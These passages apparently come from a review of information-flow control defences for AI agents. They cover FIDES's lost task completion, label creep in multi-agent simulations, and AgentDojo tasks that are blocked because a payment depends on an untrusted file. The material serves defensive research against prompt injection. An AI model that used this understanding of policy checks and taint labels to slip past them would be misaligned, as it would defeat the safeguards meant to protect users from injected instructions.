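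Most of the loss in task completion comes from hiding text rather than blocking calls. With the policy checks off, FIDES completed 61% of tasks, 23.7 points fewer than the ordinary agent. The paper's introduction gives this loss as 6.3%, which doesn't match its detailed results. Better models should reduce the loss. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

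Changing how agents are connected can also slow label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that shared tasks of up to 20 tool calls. They measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. When four of 20 calls introduced such a label, this share was about five percentage points higher if messages went through a central agent than if agents were connected directly. Dividing the work among more agents lowered the share, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the best arrangement left some label creep, so Gregory and colleagues argue that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation used no language models, so we can't infer from it how many real tasks would fail.

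Some blocked tasks would stay blocked even with a perfect tracer. In about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. For example, a user may ask the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The policy blocks the payment because the file is untrusted, and Costa and colleagues count this as correct behaviour. An accurate tracer would keep the file's label, because the payment depends on the file.
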